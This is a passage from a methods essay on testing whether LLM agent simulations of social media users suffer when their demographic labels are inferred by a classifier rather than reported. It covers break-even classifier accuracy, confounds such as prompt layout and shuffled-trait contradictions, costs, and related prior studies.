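The test would also show how accurate a classifier has to be. Suppose the label is gender, half the users are women, and each agent's error depends only on whether its own label is right. Shuffled labels are right half the time by chance, so a classifier with accuracy *a* closes a fraction 2*a* − 1 of the gap between the shuffled error and the observed error. With invented errors of 10 points for shuffled labels and 4 for observed labels, a classifier with 71% accuracy would give an error of about 7.5 points, and one with 97% accuracy about 4.4.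 If the unlabelled version had an error of 6 points, the classifier would need to be right about 83% of the time before its labels were better than no labels. Agents who influence one another won't follow the straight line exactly, but every simulator that guesses demographics has some break-even accuracy that can be found.

The inferred version might even outperform the observed one. The most likely reason would be circularity, with the inferred label acting as a proxy for the user's opinions. Such a label would be useful for prediction but misleading about gender.

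### What could go wrong with the test

The unlabelled version still contains demographic information, because the model can guess a user's age and gender from the posts, just as a classifier does. Running all four versions again without the posts would show the effect of the labels alone, but would probably make them look more important than they are in a system like SocioVerse.

Deleting the label line also changes the layout of the prompt, and GPT-5.2's behaviour in the Prisoner's Dilemma shows how much layout can matter. The unlabelled personas should therefore have a harmless detail in the same place, such as the month the account was opened. The test should use at least two layouts and several models.

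Shuffling traits between users can produce a 70-year-old who posts about school exams, and a model may respond to the contradiction by writing strangely. Errors in the shuffled version would then come from the contradiction rather than the missing information. One remedy is to swap traits only between users who seem similar from their posts. Another is to add labels that match the classifier's confusion matrix, with the mislabeled users chosen at random within each true category. Comparing these with the real inferred labels would also show whether the classifier's mistakes correlate with users' opinions.

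The labels should not affect other parts of the simulation. If they also determine who follows whom or how much each agent counts, four versions can't separate the effects, so ties and weights need their own tests. Each version is also worth running without interaction between agents, since models' answers drift even then.

People who agree to link a survey to their account are not typical users, so results from them might not hold for the majority, who post little.

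The biggest practical problem is that a thousand survey panellists scattered over a platform with hundreds of millions of users hardly ever follow one another, so there is almost no network to simulate. Researchers could show each simulated panellist the posts that the real person saw, and check whether the agent's attitude changes as the person's did. This would test how labels affect an agent's reactions to posts, but not how attitude changes spread between agents. Testing that spread would require a community small enough for most members to take part, such as a university forum, and the results might not apply to X or Weibo.

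The computing would be affordable. Four versions with 30 runs each on four models make 480 runs, which would cost between $2,400 and $48,000 at Larooij and Törnberg's prices. They assumed only 100 input tokens per decision, so prompts full of posts would cost more. But repeated runs only average out randomness in the model. They still cover only one real event, so the money might be better spent on following the same users through several.

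Researchers have already done parts of this:

- Taday Morocho and colleagues compared reported traits with no traits, but on survey questions, with no interaction.
- Pipal and colleagues compared reported and inferred race for the same voters, but didn't simulate them.
- Nudo and colleagues compared an inferred political label with a user's own posts, but had no reported party to compare it with.
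- Chang and colleagues shuffled traits among invented personas, to find out which trait the model used when choosing friends.
- Michailidis and colleagues removed party statements from reported profiles in a running network, but kept the other demographics in every version.

None of these studies ran the same simulated network once with reported labels and once with guessed labels for the same people, a comparison that would show how much guessing worsens the simulation.
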